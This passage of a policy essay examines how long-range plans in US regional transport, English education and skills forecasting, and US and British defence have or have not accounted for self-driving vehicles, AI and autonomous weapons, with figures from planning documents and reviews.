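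City governments had made no more progress. Freemark, Hudson and Zhao reviewed the plans of the 25 largest American cities and surveyed local officials for *Are Cities Prepared for Autonomous Vehicles?* *Why cities aren’t preparing for autonomous vehicles* (Bellis, 2019) summarises the survey, which covered 120 cities. Only 20 per cent of the cities agreed that they were well prepared, and less than 5 per cent had a clear plan. Officials were assessing their own cities, so the true figures may be lower. Many of them worried about heavier traffic, emptier buses and more sprawl.

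The largest count covers the 52 metropolitan planning organizations (MPOs) that serve areas of more than a million people. For *Emerging Approaches to Autonomous Vehicles in Transportation Policy and Planning*, Miller, Pendyala and colleagues (2020) searched the MPOs' plans for terms such as "autonomous" and "self-driving" in autumn 2018, read the passages they found, and repeated the exercise a year later. McAslan, Gabriele and Miller (2021) published a journal version, *Planning and Policy Directions for Autonomous Vehicles in Metropolitan Planning Organizations*.

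| Plans in force or in draft | Number of plans | Plans that name self-driving vehicles | Plans with policies on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2014 (Guerra) | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn 2018 (Miller and colleagues) | 52 | 31 | 7 |
| Autumn 2019 (Miller and colleagues) | 52 | 41 | 12 |

Routine updates account for the whole rise between 2018 and 2019. Twelve regions produced a new plan or draft in that year. Ten of them mentioned self-driving vehicles for the first time, St Louis, which had already mentioned them, added a policy, and only New Orleans still left them out. Of the eleven plans that did not mention them in 2019, ten dated from 2017 or earlier, so by then the omission mostly reflected the plan's age.

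### What planners did after naming the technology

Most of the plans described the likely effects of self-driving vehicles but went no further. Tucson's planners wrote in 2016 that self-driving vehicles and other trends might "upend current planning assumptions", but considered further study "outside the scope of the current planning effort". Denver's planners promised to monitor developments. The plans also emphasised benefits over harms. Miller and colleagues found 23 plans that predicted safety benefits and only three that discussed possible harm to safety.

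The twelve plans with policies varied widely. At least ten had a policy on infrastructure, often to install communications equipment or to keep road surfaces and lane markings in better condition. Buffalo's planners developed a travel model that accounts for how many vehicles drive themselves and how far people are willing to travel in them. Planners in Dallas–Fort Worth committed to maintaining existing roads to a standard that suits automated vehicles before building new ones, and to exploring self-driving vehicles and measures to reduce demand as an alternative to extra lanes.

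McAslan and colleagues then examined how MPOs handled all kinds of new transport technology, including electric scooters, ride-hailing apps and drones. They screened the same 52 organizations, picked 35 for close study, and checked their documents for 15 elements of good preparation. Thirty listed the technologies they were watching and 29 discussed effects. Only twelve described new planning methods, mostly scenarios, and ten addressed how they would judge whether a technology had worked. Twenty-four referred to pilot projects, but the plans did not explain how anyone would learn from the pilots. The Phoenix MPO paid for this research, though the results are largely unfavorable to MPOs.

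Between September and November 2020 the researchers also interviewed staff at 17 of the organizations. Planners at only two of them clearly treated new technology as an extension of their normal work. The others mostly regarded it as a separate subject that needed its own reports and specialists. This separation makes it easy to write a good report on self-driving cars and still leave them out of the main plan's traffic forecasts. All the interviewees had thought about making plans more flexible, but had not yet worked out how to do it.

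The Federal Highway Administration's *Preparing for Automated Vehicles and Other Emerging Technologies* (2021) records a meeting in May 2021 at which planners gave a more technical account of the difficulty. Planners from Atlanta said that their models work well with familiar inputs such as population and jobs, but that nobody knows what to enter for self-driving cars. Planners from Phoenix had entered assumptions anyway, running a range of "what if" cases in a newer kind of model that simulates each household's day. They found that automation could greatly improve access in rural areas and let children travel before they are old enough to drive. These findings are useful, but the board can't decide from them whether to widen a particular motorway.

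Between 2014 and 2020, the typical large region went from leaving self-driving vehicles out of its plan to mentioning them, and a few regions included them in their calculations. This had very little effect on which projects regions chose. McAslan and colleagues found that most MPOs selected technology projects in the same way as any others, and that some of the regions that discussed effects in depth did so in separate documents.

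### Failed predictions and working taxis

Planners who waited had good reason to distrust the forecasts. In 2016 Ford announced that its cars without steering wheels would be carrying paying passengers in 2021, and Lyft co-founder John Zimmer expected self-driving cars to provide most of the ride-hailing company's rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. None of this happened on time, and in 2022 Ford abandoned the company that was developing its system. An MPO that believed the 2016 forecasts might have cancelled bus routes or road schemes that its residents still needed in 2021.

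Some forecasters outside the industry allowed more time. Guerra wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous vehicles would probably be on sale and in use on streets and highways within 20 years. An undated commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted that self-driving cars would be on the market within ten years and become a dominant form of travel within 20. When McAslan and colleagues interviewed planners in late 2020, those in Seattle and Chicago still considered the vehicles many years away. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix.

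Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now operates on a much larger scale. Its driverless service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas and reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each: more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and smaller numbers elsewhere. The estimates add up to at least 3,600. In October the company opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month it began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

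*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the ride numbers that California's regulator publishes. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. If California's 39 million residents each make two or three trips a day, that is about one trip in 2,000. The share must be much higher in central San Francisco, but across a region these taxis are still too few to affect the case for any major road.

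Hubbard's other figure, which should interest planners more, is that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive, because they are on their way to the next customer or waiting for one. At that rate, a person who switches from their own car to a Waymo taxi roughly doubles the traffic each trip causes. If a tenth of all car travel moved to such taxis, total traffic would rise by almost 10 per cent, even if nobody travelled any further than before. The effect could be smaller, because conventional taxis also drive empty and the share of empty miles may fall as the service grows denser. Atlanta's planners had no such figure in 2021, but they can now enter this one in a model.

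The failed predictions are a weaker defence for a twenty-year plan than for a five-year one. A plan adopted in 2014 had to cover the years to 2034 or later, and by its twelfth year passengers could hail a driverless car in more than a dozen American cities. Planners could have assumed that the industry was ten years too optimistic and still expected the technology to arrive well before the plan's final year.

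### A draft plan from 2026

The counts of regional plans stop in 2020, and most regions have revised their plans since. San Francisco's MPO, for example, went on to test its plan for 2050 against several possible futures, as McAslan and colleagues note. A current example at the state level is the Missouri Department of Transportation's draft *2026 Long-Range Transportation Plan*, which sets out how Missouri will invest in its transport system up to 2050. A state plan cannot show what MPOs are doing. But the department owns what it plans for, including 33,814 miles of highway and 10,427 bridges, so it has less excuse than an MPO for treating self-driving vehicles as someone else's responsibility.

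In the draft's chapter on new technologies, officials describe self-driving vehicles as "transformative". They name five interstate highways as the main corridors for these vehicles and propose trials of electronically linked lorry convoys. They also suggest that detailed digital models of Kansas City and St Louis would attract companies like Waymo and Tesla, which is a doubtful reason to build the models, since Waymo makes its own maps. The passages on self-driving vehicles contain no revised traffic forecast and no road project that depends on one. Interstate 70 is first on the list of corridors, but the chapter does not connect this to the roughly $2.8 billion Missouri is already spending to give most of the highway a third lane in each direction.

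By the scale of inclusion set out earlier, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | What the planners did about self-driving vehicles | Degree of inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, in force in 2014 | Noted the uncertainty in a sidebar | Mentioned |
| Tucson, 2016 | Expected upheaval and put off studying it | Mentioned |
| Buffalo, 2018 | Built them into a regional travel model | Put into numbers |
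| Dallas–Fort Worth, 2018 | Put maintenance before new roads and promised to explore alternatives to extra lanes | Mentioned, with a policy that could change decisions |
| Missouri, 2026 draft | Described corridors, trials and possible operators | Mentioned |

Dallas–Fort Worth is the hardest to grade. It would belong in the highest category if its board had removed a planned lane because of the policy. Promising to explore alternatives is a weaker commitment, and a region with a growing population would probably want to maintain its roads well with or without self-driving vehicles.

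### Which projects would planners have decided differently?

Planners can fairly argue that even a perfect forecast in 2014 would have left much of a regional plan unchanged, including its spending on road and bridge maintenance. Roads last for decades. Bridges need repair and roads need resurfacing whether people or computers drive on them, and clear lane markings help both.

Extra lanes are a more difficult case because the technology could either strengthen or weaken the argument for them. Cars that communicate with each other can travel closer together, which lets a lane carry more of them. Cheaper and easier travel, along with empty cars, adds traffic. If a lane's capacity rises by a fraction *c* and traffic rises by a fraction *d*, then

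crowding compared with today = (1 + *d*) / (1 + *c*)

If self-driving cars increase a road's capacity by 20 per cent and its traffic by 10 per cent, the road becomes about 8 per cent less crowded. If they increase capacity by 5 per cent and traffic by 25 per cent, it becomes 19 per cent more crowded. A planner in 2014 could have defended either pair of estimates and so used self-driving cars to justify almost any decision about a motorway.

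Traffic is likely to rise before road capacity does. Self-driving taxis add empty miles as soon as they enter service, but large gains in capacity require most cars on the road to be automated, which will take many years because people keep cars for a long time. At a symposium that the Cato Institute describes, participants came close to agreeing on only one prediction, that self-driving cars would increase driving. If they were right, planners who ignored the technology probably built too little road capacity for the 2030s, if anything. Even so, charging for empty miles would be a better response than widening motorways. A state could introduce a charge within a few years of deciding to, whereas a large road takes ten years or more, and it could lower or abolish the charge if the forecast proved wrong.

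The Cato commentary makes the opposite case about public transport. It argues that MPOs lock themselves into streetcars and light rail, which take decades to finish and which self-driving cars may make obsolete, and that politicians will not stop a project once it has begun. It recommends short-term plans and facilities that many kinds of vehicle can use. The point about politicians is strong, because it means that updating a plan every four or five years offers less protection than it seems to. But some of these recommendations had already appeared in a 2007 book by the same writer, so self-driving cars added to an existing case against rail.

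The fewer people ride a rail line, the more exposed it is to competition from driverless vehicles. A full commuter train carries about a thousand people through a corridor that could not hold a thousand taxis, let alone the empty ones returning for more passengers. A lightly used suburban line has no such advantage, and shared driverless vans might serve its riders better at lower cost. An MPO considering such a line in 2014 could have run buses on the route for ten years before deciding whether to lay rails.

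Parking is probably the clearest example. A multi-storey car park at an airport or a station may take decades to repay its loans from fees, and a self-driving car that drops its passenger at the door and leaves pays no fee. Some planners expected self-driving cars to cut parking demand by as much as 75 per cent. Even a much smaller fall could bankrupt a garage that needs to be nearly full. But cities, airports and private developers make most of these decisions, so a better MPO plan would have helped only if they had read it.

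Acting early also cost some agencies money that others saved by waiting. Many agencies prepared for automated cars by fitting traffic signals with short-range radios that could communicate with passing vehicles. In November 2020 the federal communications regulator gave much of the band these radios used to other uses and chose a rival standard for the rest. Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, was still using the old radios in 2021, though its officials had designed their applications so that they could be moved to a newer system. Missouri's draft still lists the change of standard as something to plan for. Waymo's taxis navigate with their own cameras, lasers, radar and maps, and do not need roadside radios.

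The planners' defence therefore holds for repairs, for roadside equipment, and for most roads that they had to build before about 2020. It is weaker for the few expensive projects that would take ten years to build and be worth building only if people kept travelling as they do now. Planners could have found these projects without a reliable forecast by stress-testing each proposed project under two scenarios, one in which self-driving cars increased traffic by 20 per cent and one in which they reduced it by 10 per cent. They could then have postponed or redesigned any project that was worth building in only one scenario. British planners have a standard technology scenario for this purpose. American planners can use a federal program called TMIP-EMAT, which, as McAslan and colleagues explain, runs a region's existing travel model many times with different shares of self-driving vehicles.

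## Education: curricula, teacher numbers and skills forecasts

A child who started school in England in September 2026 will leave at eighteen in 2040 and may work until about 2090. England's national curriculum sets out what state schools should teach up to the age of 16. British ministers have ordered only five reviews of it since it began in 1989, whereas American regions rewrite their transport plans every four or five years. Becky Francis chaired the panel for the latest, the Curriculum and Assessment Review. Its report, *Building a world-class curriculum for all* (2025), recommended a full review about once a decade.

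Under the UK Government's *Government Response to the Curriculum and Assessment Review* (2025), ministers aim to publish the new curriculum by spring 2027, and schools will start teaching it in September 2028. New GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, will follow in 2029 and 2030, and new A levels, the main academic exams at 18, in 2031 and 2032. The review panel began work in July 2024, so the process from review to classroom takes just over four years. If the next review starts in 2034 and takes as long, its curriculum will reach classrooms in autumn 2038, a few months after the child who started school this year has sat GCSEs. Unless ministers update the curriculum in between, that child will spend nearly all of compulsory schooling on content that officials are drafting now.

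### Teaching pupils to use AI

The panel found few references to AI in the current curriculum. The computing curriculum for 14- to 16-year-olds has only three bullet points. The panel recommended that computing lessons cover AI explicitly, so that pupils learn how it works, what it can and can't do, and how to use it "without becoming dependent on it". It advised against naming particular products because software changes quickly. It also proposed replacing the computer science GCSE with a broader one in computing. Ministers accepted all the panel's recommendations on school subjects. They promised lessons on AI literacy and on bias in technology, and said they would explore a qualification in data science and AI at A-level standard.

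In February 2026 the Department for Education asked BCS, the professional body for computing, to lead the drafting of the new computing curriculum (Computing at School, 2026, *New computing curriculum will teach AI awareness and digital literacy*). The schools minister told Parliament that a public consultation would open in September (Gould, 2026, *Curriculum*). It opened on 30 November, with the department's *Education for all* (2026). That morning a trade news site had run the headline *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul* (Woollacott, 2026). The headline probably refers to the broader computing GCSE, because the department's *The draft national curriculum in England* (2026) lists computing but no separate subject for AI.

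Adding AI to computing lessons will have limited reach because few older pupils take computing. In 2024/25, 13 per cent of pupils took the computer science GCSE (20 per cent of boys and 6 per cent of girls). Schools are supposed to teach computing to everyone up to 16, but in the panel's poll, about 80 per cent of teachers in schools run by local authorities said that only GCSE candidates were taught it after 14. Computing's share of teaching time for 14- to 16-year-olds fell from 5 per cent in 2011/12 to 2 per cent in 2024/25. Unless schools find the hours and the teachers, most 15-year-olds will not be taught the new material on AI.

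### Does AI change what is worth learning?

The panel called AI transformative and thought it likely to change work significantly, but concluded that "subject-specific knowledge remains the best investment" for young people. It reasoned that nobody knows AI's long-term effects, that skills with a particular tool go out of date quickly, and that people need knowledge of their own to recognise a false claim. Ministers added that pupils make sense of new ideas using what they already know.

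These are good reasons to teach a broad core, but a ministry can't use them to decide how much of each subject to teach. Outside computing and media literacy, the main changes address other concerns, such as climate change, managing money and spoken English. The panel wanted to keep exams partly because they limit the risks that generative AI poses to assessment. But its first reason was that exams are the fairest way to assess pupils nationally, so the panel would presumably have wanted to keep them anyway.

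Design and technology is an example of what a fuller treatment might have covered. In 2009/10, 40 per cent of pupils took a GCSE in the subject, which then included food technology. By 2024/25 only 11 per cent took design and technology and 8 per cent took food, and more than a third of mainstream state schools entered no pupils for design and technology. The panel wants to refresh the subject by bringing it closer to modern design practice and adding sustainability. It seems plausible that AI will take over office work well before it can do practical work, and if so, that would be a further and perhaps stronger reason to revive the subject.

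The Royal Society (2025), Britain's academy of sciences, asked the government to be more ambitious than the panel and ministers had been. But the failings it named included limited access to science and weak data and maths literacy, and the remedy for those is more of the general knowledge the panel was defending.

The panel proposed light updates between full reviews to keep the curriculum current, especially where digital technology changes quickly. Ministers promised to consider how best to do this. The safeguard is sensible, but it falls short of an adaptive plan because nobody has specified what evidence about AI would prompt an update. The panel also wanted officials to avoid adding content wherever possible, so these updates could replace an outdated lesson on chatbots but could hardly change how much of the school week each subject gets.

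### How many teachers to train

The Department for Education calculates each year how many people should start postgraduate teacher training. It explains the method in the Department for Education's *Methodology for 2026 to 2027 PGITT trainee need and drivers analysis* (2026). The modellers begin with demand:

teachers needed = forecast pupils / forecast pupils per teacher

The modellers assume that schools had enough teachers at the last census, in November 2024. NHS unions objected to the same kind of assumption in health planning. The modellers then adjust the number of pupils per teacher to follow the past pattern, in which classes grew when pupil numbers rose and shrank when they fell. For secondary schools, they divide the total number of teachers among subjects according to each subject's current share of teaching hours.

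On the supply side, they estimate how many teachers will leave, using separate rates for those over and under 55. They also take account of official economic forecasts, because teachers are more likely to stay when their pay compares well with pay elsewhere. They subtract the people they expect to return to teaching or to qualify by other routes. The remainder is the number of new teachers who must come from postgraduate training, and a last step allows for trainees who drop out, work part-time or take jobs elsewhere:

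trainees needed = new teachers needed / (full-time rate × completion rate × employment rate)

The Department for Education's *Teacher demand and postgraduate trainee need* for 2026/27 estimates that schools will need 413,600 qualified teachers in 2027/28. About 375,300 will stay on from the year before and 25,500 will arrive by other routes, which leaves 12,800 to be newly trained. To produce that many, 20,800 trainees must start, 23 per cent fewer than the year before, because pupil numbers are falling, more teachers are staying, and recruitment has improved.

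If too few people trained in the previous two years, the modellers add places to make up the shortfall. The National Foundation for Educational Research's *Is the teacher supply challenge finally over?* calls this adjustment a major feature of secondary targets since 2020. The adjustment makes these targets volatile. In physics, for example, the modellers last year expected a deficit of 297 teachers and added 492 trainees to close it. This year they expect a surplus of 109, so they added none, and the number of trainees needed fell from 1,410 to 810.

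The method includes no assumption about AI or any other technology, even though ministers expect technology to help. They promote Aila, an AI assistant for planning lessons, partly to reduce teachers' workload.

If AI let schools teach the same pupils with 1 per cent fewer teachers in 2027/28, they would need about 4,100 fewer teachers. Since all of the reduction would fall on new recruits, the number of trainees needed would drop from 20,800 to about 14,100. A modeller whose estimate of AI's effect on teacher numbers was wrong by one percentage point would therefore get the training target wrong by about a third.

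Leaving AI out is a reasonable choice here. Postgraduate training usually takes one year, officials recalculate the target annually, and about one in eleven teachers leaves each year, so the Department can correct a mistake far faster than the NHS can correct a shortage of consultants. If AI makes the job easier and more teachers stay, or if schools manage with fewer teachers, the change will show up in the census. The response would be slow but tolerable. On the present schedule, the November 2026 census will inform the target for people who start training in autumn 2028 and begin teaching a year later.

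The method causes more trouble when another part of the same ministry has already made a decision. Ministers want every pupil to learn about AI in computing lessons from September 2028. The modellers hold computing's share of teaching hours constant, and they include a new policy, such as an expanded GCSE, only once it is fully developed and ready to start. This year they included none, and the target for computing trainees fell by 37 per cent. Universities may recruit more than the target, and people who start training in autumn 2027 will still qualify in time for the new curriculum, but next year's target is the last that can supply newly trained teachers for its first term.

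### Forecasting jobs and skills

Colleges and universities use occupational projections, among other evidence, to decide which courses to expand. British and American forecasters build these in much the same way. They project the growth of the economy, divide it among industries, and split each industry's workforce into occupations:

jobs in an occupation = sum over industries of (jobs in the industry × the occupation's share of them)

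Technology enters skills forecasts mainly through each occupation's share of an industry's jobs. Suppose an invented industry has 100,000 workers, including 8,000 clerks. If the industry grows by 10 per cent over a decade while software reduces the clerks' share from 8 to 5 per cent, the number of clerks falls to 5,500. This would affect school leavers much more than existing clerks. If 3,000 clerks retire or change occupation during the decade, employers need to hire only 500, instead of the 3,000 needed to keep the number steady. The number of jobs falls by 31 per cent, but the number of openings, which is what matters to a college deciding how many clerks to train, falls by 83 per cent.

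The best-known British projections come from the Skills Imperative 2035, a research programme led by NFER. Its researchers published their first occupational projections in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. They allowed for automation by extending past trends and by modelling a scenario with faster technological change, but they could not have known how quickly software would become able to write. NFER revised its skills projections in 2024 and warned in the programme's final report, in November 2025, that up to three million jobs in declining occupations could disappear by 2035, with AI among the causes.

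The curriculum panel used the 2024 revision to support its case for spoken English. Communication and English language both ranked in the top 20 of 161 skills for current demand and for expected growth. The panel's evidence on digital skills was older. It cited a 2021 survey in which 37 per cent of businesses lacked advanced digital skills, a category that included coding. A 2022 report put programming, graphic design, data analysis and web development in the same category. AI has since become good at much of this work, including the long software tasks that METR measures. Employers may still want many people who understand code well enough to direct and check AI, but a 2021 survey can't show whether they do.

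The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes new ten-year projections every year, so it can respond sooner. In February 2025 its economists described how they had included AI in the projections for 2023 to 2033, one occupation at a time. They expected the number of insurance claims adjusters to fall by about 4 per cent, because software can assess many claims, and the number of software developers to grow by about 18 per cent, because businesses would want more software, including AI systems. They generally assumed that technology changes employment gradually, as it has in the past. That assumption has worked well for most inventions, but it excludes the rapid displacement that some AI forecasters expect. The Bureau also gives colleges a single projection for each occupation instead of a range.

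### Estonia moves first

In February 2025, without waiting for a curriculum review, Estonia's government announced AI Leap, a partnership with technology companies to give upper secondary schools AI tools and train teachers to use them. It planned to begin that September with about 20,000 pupils aged 16 and 17 and 3,000 teachers, and to add vocational schools a year later. That is seven months from announcement to planned start, compared with more than four years from the launch of England's review to the first lessons. The comparison somewhat overstates Estonia's speed, because a ministry can buy software much faster than it can rewrite a dozen subjects and their exams.

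It is too early to know whether the pupils have benefited. Those who started upper secondary school in September 2025 will finish in 2028, so there is no evidence yet of how they do at university or at work. Learning will also be hard to measure, because the programme covers most of a year group and leaves few similar pupils without the tools to compare them with. Researchers can count how many pupils use AI, but heavy use could mean that pupils are learning more or that they are letting the software do their homework. A fairer test would compare how well these pupils and earlier year groups solve unfamiliar problems without the software.

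The documents and programmes compare as follows on the scale of inclusion:

| Document or programme | What its makers did about AI | Degree of inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum and Assessment Review and government response, 2025 | Added AI to computing and kept the balance of other subjects broadly as it was | Changing a decision in computing, mentioned elsewhere |
| Teacher training targets, 2026/27 | Made no assumption about technology | Absent |
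| Skills Imperative 2035, 2022 projections | Modelled automation in general, before ChatGPT | Put into numbers, without generative AI |
| US occupational projections, 2023–33 | Adjusted selected occupations for AI | Put into numbers |
| AI Leap, Estonia, 2025 | Committed to tools and teacher training | Changing a decision |

### General knowledge and vocational choices

The panel's claim that knowledge is the best investment amounts to an argument that a broad education is useful in any future. The argument is strong for basic skills. Employers will keep asking for literacy and numeracy if AI changes little, and people will still need to read a contract, judge a statistic and notice when a confident answer is wrong even if AI does most office work. Schools still have much to do in teaching these skills. Of 3,400 seventeen-year-olds who had a low grade 2 in GCSE maths and resat the exam in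 November 2024, only about 50 reached grade 4, the standard pass.

The argument is weaker for the later years of school. A pupil who spends an extra two hours a week on one academic subject gives up two hours of something else, and the general value of knowledge does not show which is the better use of the time. It is even less help to a sixteen-year-old choosing between bookkeeping and electrical installation. Both need maths and English, but software may take over much of bookkeeping while people are still needed to wire houses.

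England asks many pupils to make such a choice at 16. T Levels are two-year technical courses for those who already know which career they want. The panel proposed broader vocational courses, called V Levels, partly for those who have chosen a sector but not an occupation. A student who started a T Level in September 2026 will finish in 2028. The panel's figures for priority occupations run only to 2030, which covers the first two years of a career that could last almost fifty. V Levels therefore look like the safer default for office and digital work, where a narrow specialism could lose its value soonest. For trades such as plumbing, a broader course would mostly leave students less skilled at the trade.

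Ministers can move pupils between courses quickly. In 2017/18 they stopped counting one popular computing certificate in school performance tables, and the share of pupils taking technical awards in information technology fell from 30 to 9 per cent in a single year. The government therefore has little need to predict in 2026 which jobs will be in demand in 2040. Each year, it could publish the share of recent students on each vocational course who found work in the field they trained for, and cut or redesign a course when that share falls below a level fixed in advance. The planned qualification in data science and AI would be a good place to start, because it is likely to go out of date sooner than most courses.

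## Defence: force plans that changed and plans that did not

A defence ministry can rarely correct a mistake as quickly as an education ministry can redesign a vocational course, because warships and fighter aircraft often take ten to twenty years to design and build and then serve for thirty or more. The Royal Air Force's Typhoon fighter first flew in 1994, and the British government intends to keep it in service into the 2040s.

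Defence planners also have an opponent who can exploit delay. If the NHS adopts scan-reading software five years late, patients wait longer than they had to, but an army that adopts drones five years late may lose to an enemy that adopted them on time. This gives defence planners a strong reason to move early. But the enemy may also attack next year with ordinary artillery, and an army that has scrapped its guns to pay for software could lose that war.

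### War games as a test of plans

Planners use war games to study such choices. Teams play the opposing sides and make decisions in turn, while umpires or computer models work out the results. A war game is like a stress test in which a thinking opponent looks for the plan's weak points. Players can discover, for example, that an enemy would go round a defence that took a decade to build.

The method is much weaker for making predictions. The results depend on rules about how well each weapon works, and nobody can check those rules in peacetime for a weapon that no army has used. Large games are also expensive, so planners play them too few times to estimate a probability.

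The sponsor can also set aside a result it doesn't like. In 2002 the Pentagon spent about $250 million on an exercise called Millennium Challenge, partly to test new ways of fighting that relied on better information technology. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, sent his orders by motorcycle so that nobody could intercept them, and sank sixteen American ships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers returned the ships to the exercise, restricted what he could do and carried on.

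### The US Marines give up their tanks

In March 2020, General David Berger, then head of the US Marine Corps, published Force Design 2030, a ten-year plan to rebuild the Corps for a possible war with China. The Marines had spent most of the previous two decades fighting on land in Iraq and Afghanistan. Berger wanted small units that could hide on islands in the western Pacific and fire missiles at ships.

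He drew on a series of war games. Marine Corps Times' *The Marines want to get rid of their tanks. Here's why* (2020) reports two lessons from them. The side that shoots first has a "decisive advantage", and forces that can operate within range of the enemy's long-range weapons are more useful than forces that have to move out of range quickly. Tanks are poorly suited to operating within that range because they are hard to hide and need a lot of fuel.

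Berger abolished all three tank battalions, along with the Corps' police battalions and bridging companies. He also planned to cut its cannon batteries from 21 to 5 and its total strength by about 12,000 people. The savings would pay for more missile batteries and drone squadrons. The Marines gave up their tanks within about two years, long before most of the new equipment was ready.

In 2022 a group of retired generals, including Van Riper and several former heads of the Corps, campaigned publicly against the plan. They argued that the Marines have to respond to any crisis anywhere, and that Berger had shaped them for one opponent in one region. Tanks had served the Marines well in cities, where anti-ship missiles are little use. The critics also distrusted the games, most of which were secret, so outsiders could not examine the rules.

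The U.S. Marine Corps answered in its *Force Design 2030 Annual Update May 2022* (2022) that the new force "must and will fulfill our crisis response mandate". That promise is no substitute for a test. But the Corps' leaders were still adjusting the plan as they learned more, and raised the number of cannon batteries they would keep from five to seven.

The critics had the better argument about method. Even if a game set among Pacific islands shows that tanks would be of little use there, Marines might still need them in Korea or in a besieged city. A proper stress test would have compared the old and new forces in several different wars. Berger's defenders can reply that the US Army still has thousands of tanks and can send some to support the Marines. The decision was therefore a much smaller gamble for the United States than for the Corps.

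Berger's successor, Eric Smith, has kept to the plan since 2023. The Corps has formed two of the new island regiments, in Hawaii and in Okinawa. The regiments need small landing ships to move between islands, but the Navy abandoned its first attempt to buy them in December 2024 because the bids were too high, and took another year to choose an existing Dutch design. The delay means the Marines gave up their old equipment years before they could make full use of the new equipment.

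The war in Ukraine has not settled the argument about tanks. Russia has lost thousands of them, many to cheap drones, yet both armies still use them, and Ukraine asked its allies for more. The Marines have not fought the war that Berger planned for either. But new technology changed what the Corps bought and gave up, so Force Design 2030 ranks at the highest degree of inclusion, whether or not the plan proves wise.

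### Britain's review and the plan to pay for it

The British government published its Strategic Defence Review on 2 June 2025. George Robertson, a former head of NATO, led the three outside reviewers. They made a shift to autonomy and AI an immediate priority. They also proposed that the Army move to a mix of 20 per cent crewed equipment, 40 per cent drones it could hope to reuse, and 40 per cent shells, missiles and drones it would use once.

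The reviewers left the detailed budget to the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), which also replaced an older ten-year plan that covered only equipment. Shephard Media's *UK watchdog reveals $22 billion hole in military equipment plan* reports that the last edition of the older plan had costs of £305.5 billion against a budget of £288.6 billion, a shortfall of £16.9 billion.

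The government struggled to pay for the new plan as well. In mid-June 2026, *UK does not have the money to 'fix' the DIP* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the plan was nine months late and that several officials had resigned in protest over its funding. A parliamentary committee warned that the delay was raising costs and damaging Britain's credibility with its allies, according to Public Finance's *Military spending plan delays undermine credibility with allies, PAC warns* (2026). The ministry published the plan on 30 June.

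The defence plan remains in force under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The chancellor, John Healey, said in his October budget that other departments would give up money to fill a £4.7 billion gap in the plan (Defense News, *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'*, 2026). The ministry must publish its first annual progress report by July 2027.

### Where the money goes

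The ministry calls AI the most important of the technologies that are changing war. It plans to spend £298 billion over the four years to 2029/30, including these amounts:

| Purpose | Four-year spending | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| People and veterans | £78.5bn | 26% |
| Nuclear weapons and submarines | £63.6bn | 21% |
| Aircraft | £27.8bn | 9% |
| Land forces | £19.2bn | 6% |
| Ships, apart from nuclear submarines | £18.0bn | 6% |
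| Digital networks and targeting | £7.5bn | 2.5% |
| Autonomous systems, across all services | Over £5bn | About 2% |
| Four programmes specifically for AI | £0.3bn | 0.1% |

The last two rows overlap with the others. More than a fifth of the money for autonomous systems, £1.1 billion, goes to a joint minehunting project with France that began long before the review.

The ministry plans to spend far more on crewed equipment. It has set aside £16.2 billion for three crewed fighters (the Typhoon, the American F-35 and a new aircraft that Britain is developing with Italy and Japan), 54 times the £300 million for a programme to develop autonomous jets. *UK DIP 2026* (Jennings, 2026) calls the new crewed fighter one of the plan's clear winners. The Army will get £4.4 billion for its Challenger 3 tanks and its Ajax and Boxer armoured vehicles. A ministry official told reporters, including Janes,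 on the morning of publication that "we're spending like crazy" on these three vehicles.

These comparisons make the ministry look more conservative than it is. Drones are cheap, so an army could change how it fights without spending much of its budget on them. AI will also run inside larger projects, such as the new fighter and the £1.8 billion network that connects sensors to weapons, and the ministry does not list the cost of AI separately. The ministry also expects to raise its yearly spending on "AI and autonomy" from £380 million to £1.3 billion, and the share of equipment purchases that it classes as novel technology from 12 to 16 per cent. But the largest category within novel technology is "other", at about £3.9 billion over the four years, so it is hard to judge how much of this spending is novel.

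A better test is whether the ministry cancelled or replaced anything because of the technology, and it did. The Navy had been considering a new crewed destroyer and a new frigate, but the ministry now plans a fleet that mixes crewed ships with uncrewed vessels carrying missiles and radar. The Army will start to retire its Wildcat reconnaissance helicopters early, from 2027, and rely partly on drones instead. Money also played a role, as it did in the leaked NHS plan. The ministry describes its previous plans for the Navy as unaffordable as well as out of date, so it might have cancelled the destroyer anyway. But it probably chose uncrewed missile ships as the replacement because it expected technology to advance.

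### What the British plan leaves out

The ministry treats AI mainly as a tool that helps its current forces see, decide and shoot faster. One of the four AI programmes, a £100 million project called FRONTIER, is partly meant to prepare for what the ministry calls "Transformational AI". In its chapter on AI, the ministry does not define this term or describe how the armed forces would differ if such AI arrived.

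Of the plans with such a gap, the one for submarines is the most expensive. The ministry will spend £47 billion on submarines in four years, and the first of its new missile submarines will enter service in the early 2030s and probably serve into the 2060s. They are useful only if an enemy can't find them. The ministry is paying for AI that sorts through underwater recordings to find Russian submarines. If that works well, Russia may one day be able to find British submarines the same way. The chapter on nuclear forces has no scenario in which the oceans become easier to search, although officials may well have studied one in secret. Publishing such a scenario need not reveal anything sensitive, and it could help Parliament judge plans for the next class of submarine, which the ministry wants to start defining within a few years.

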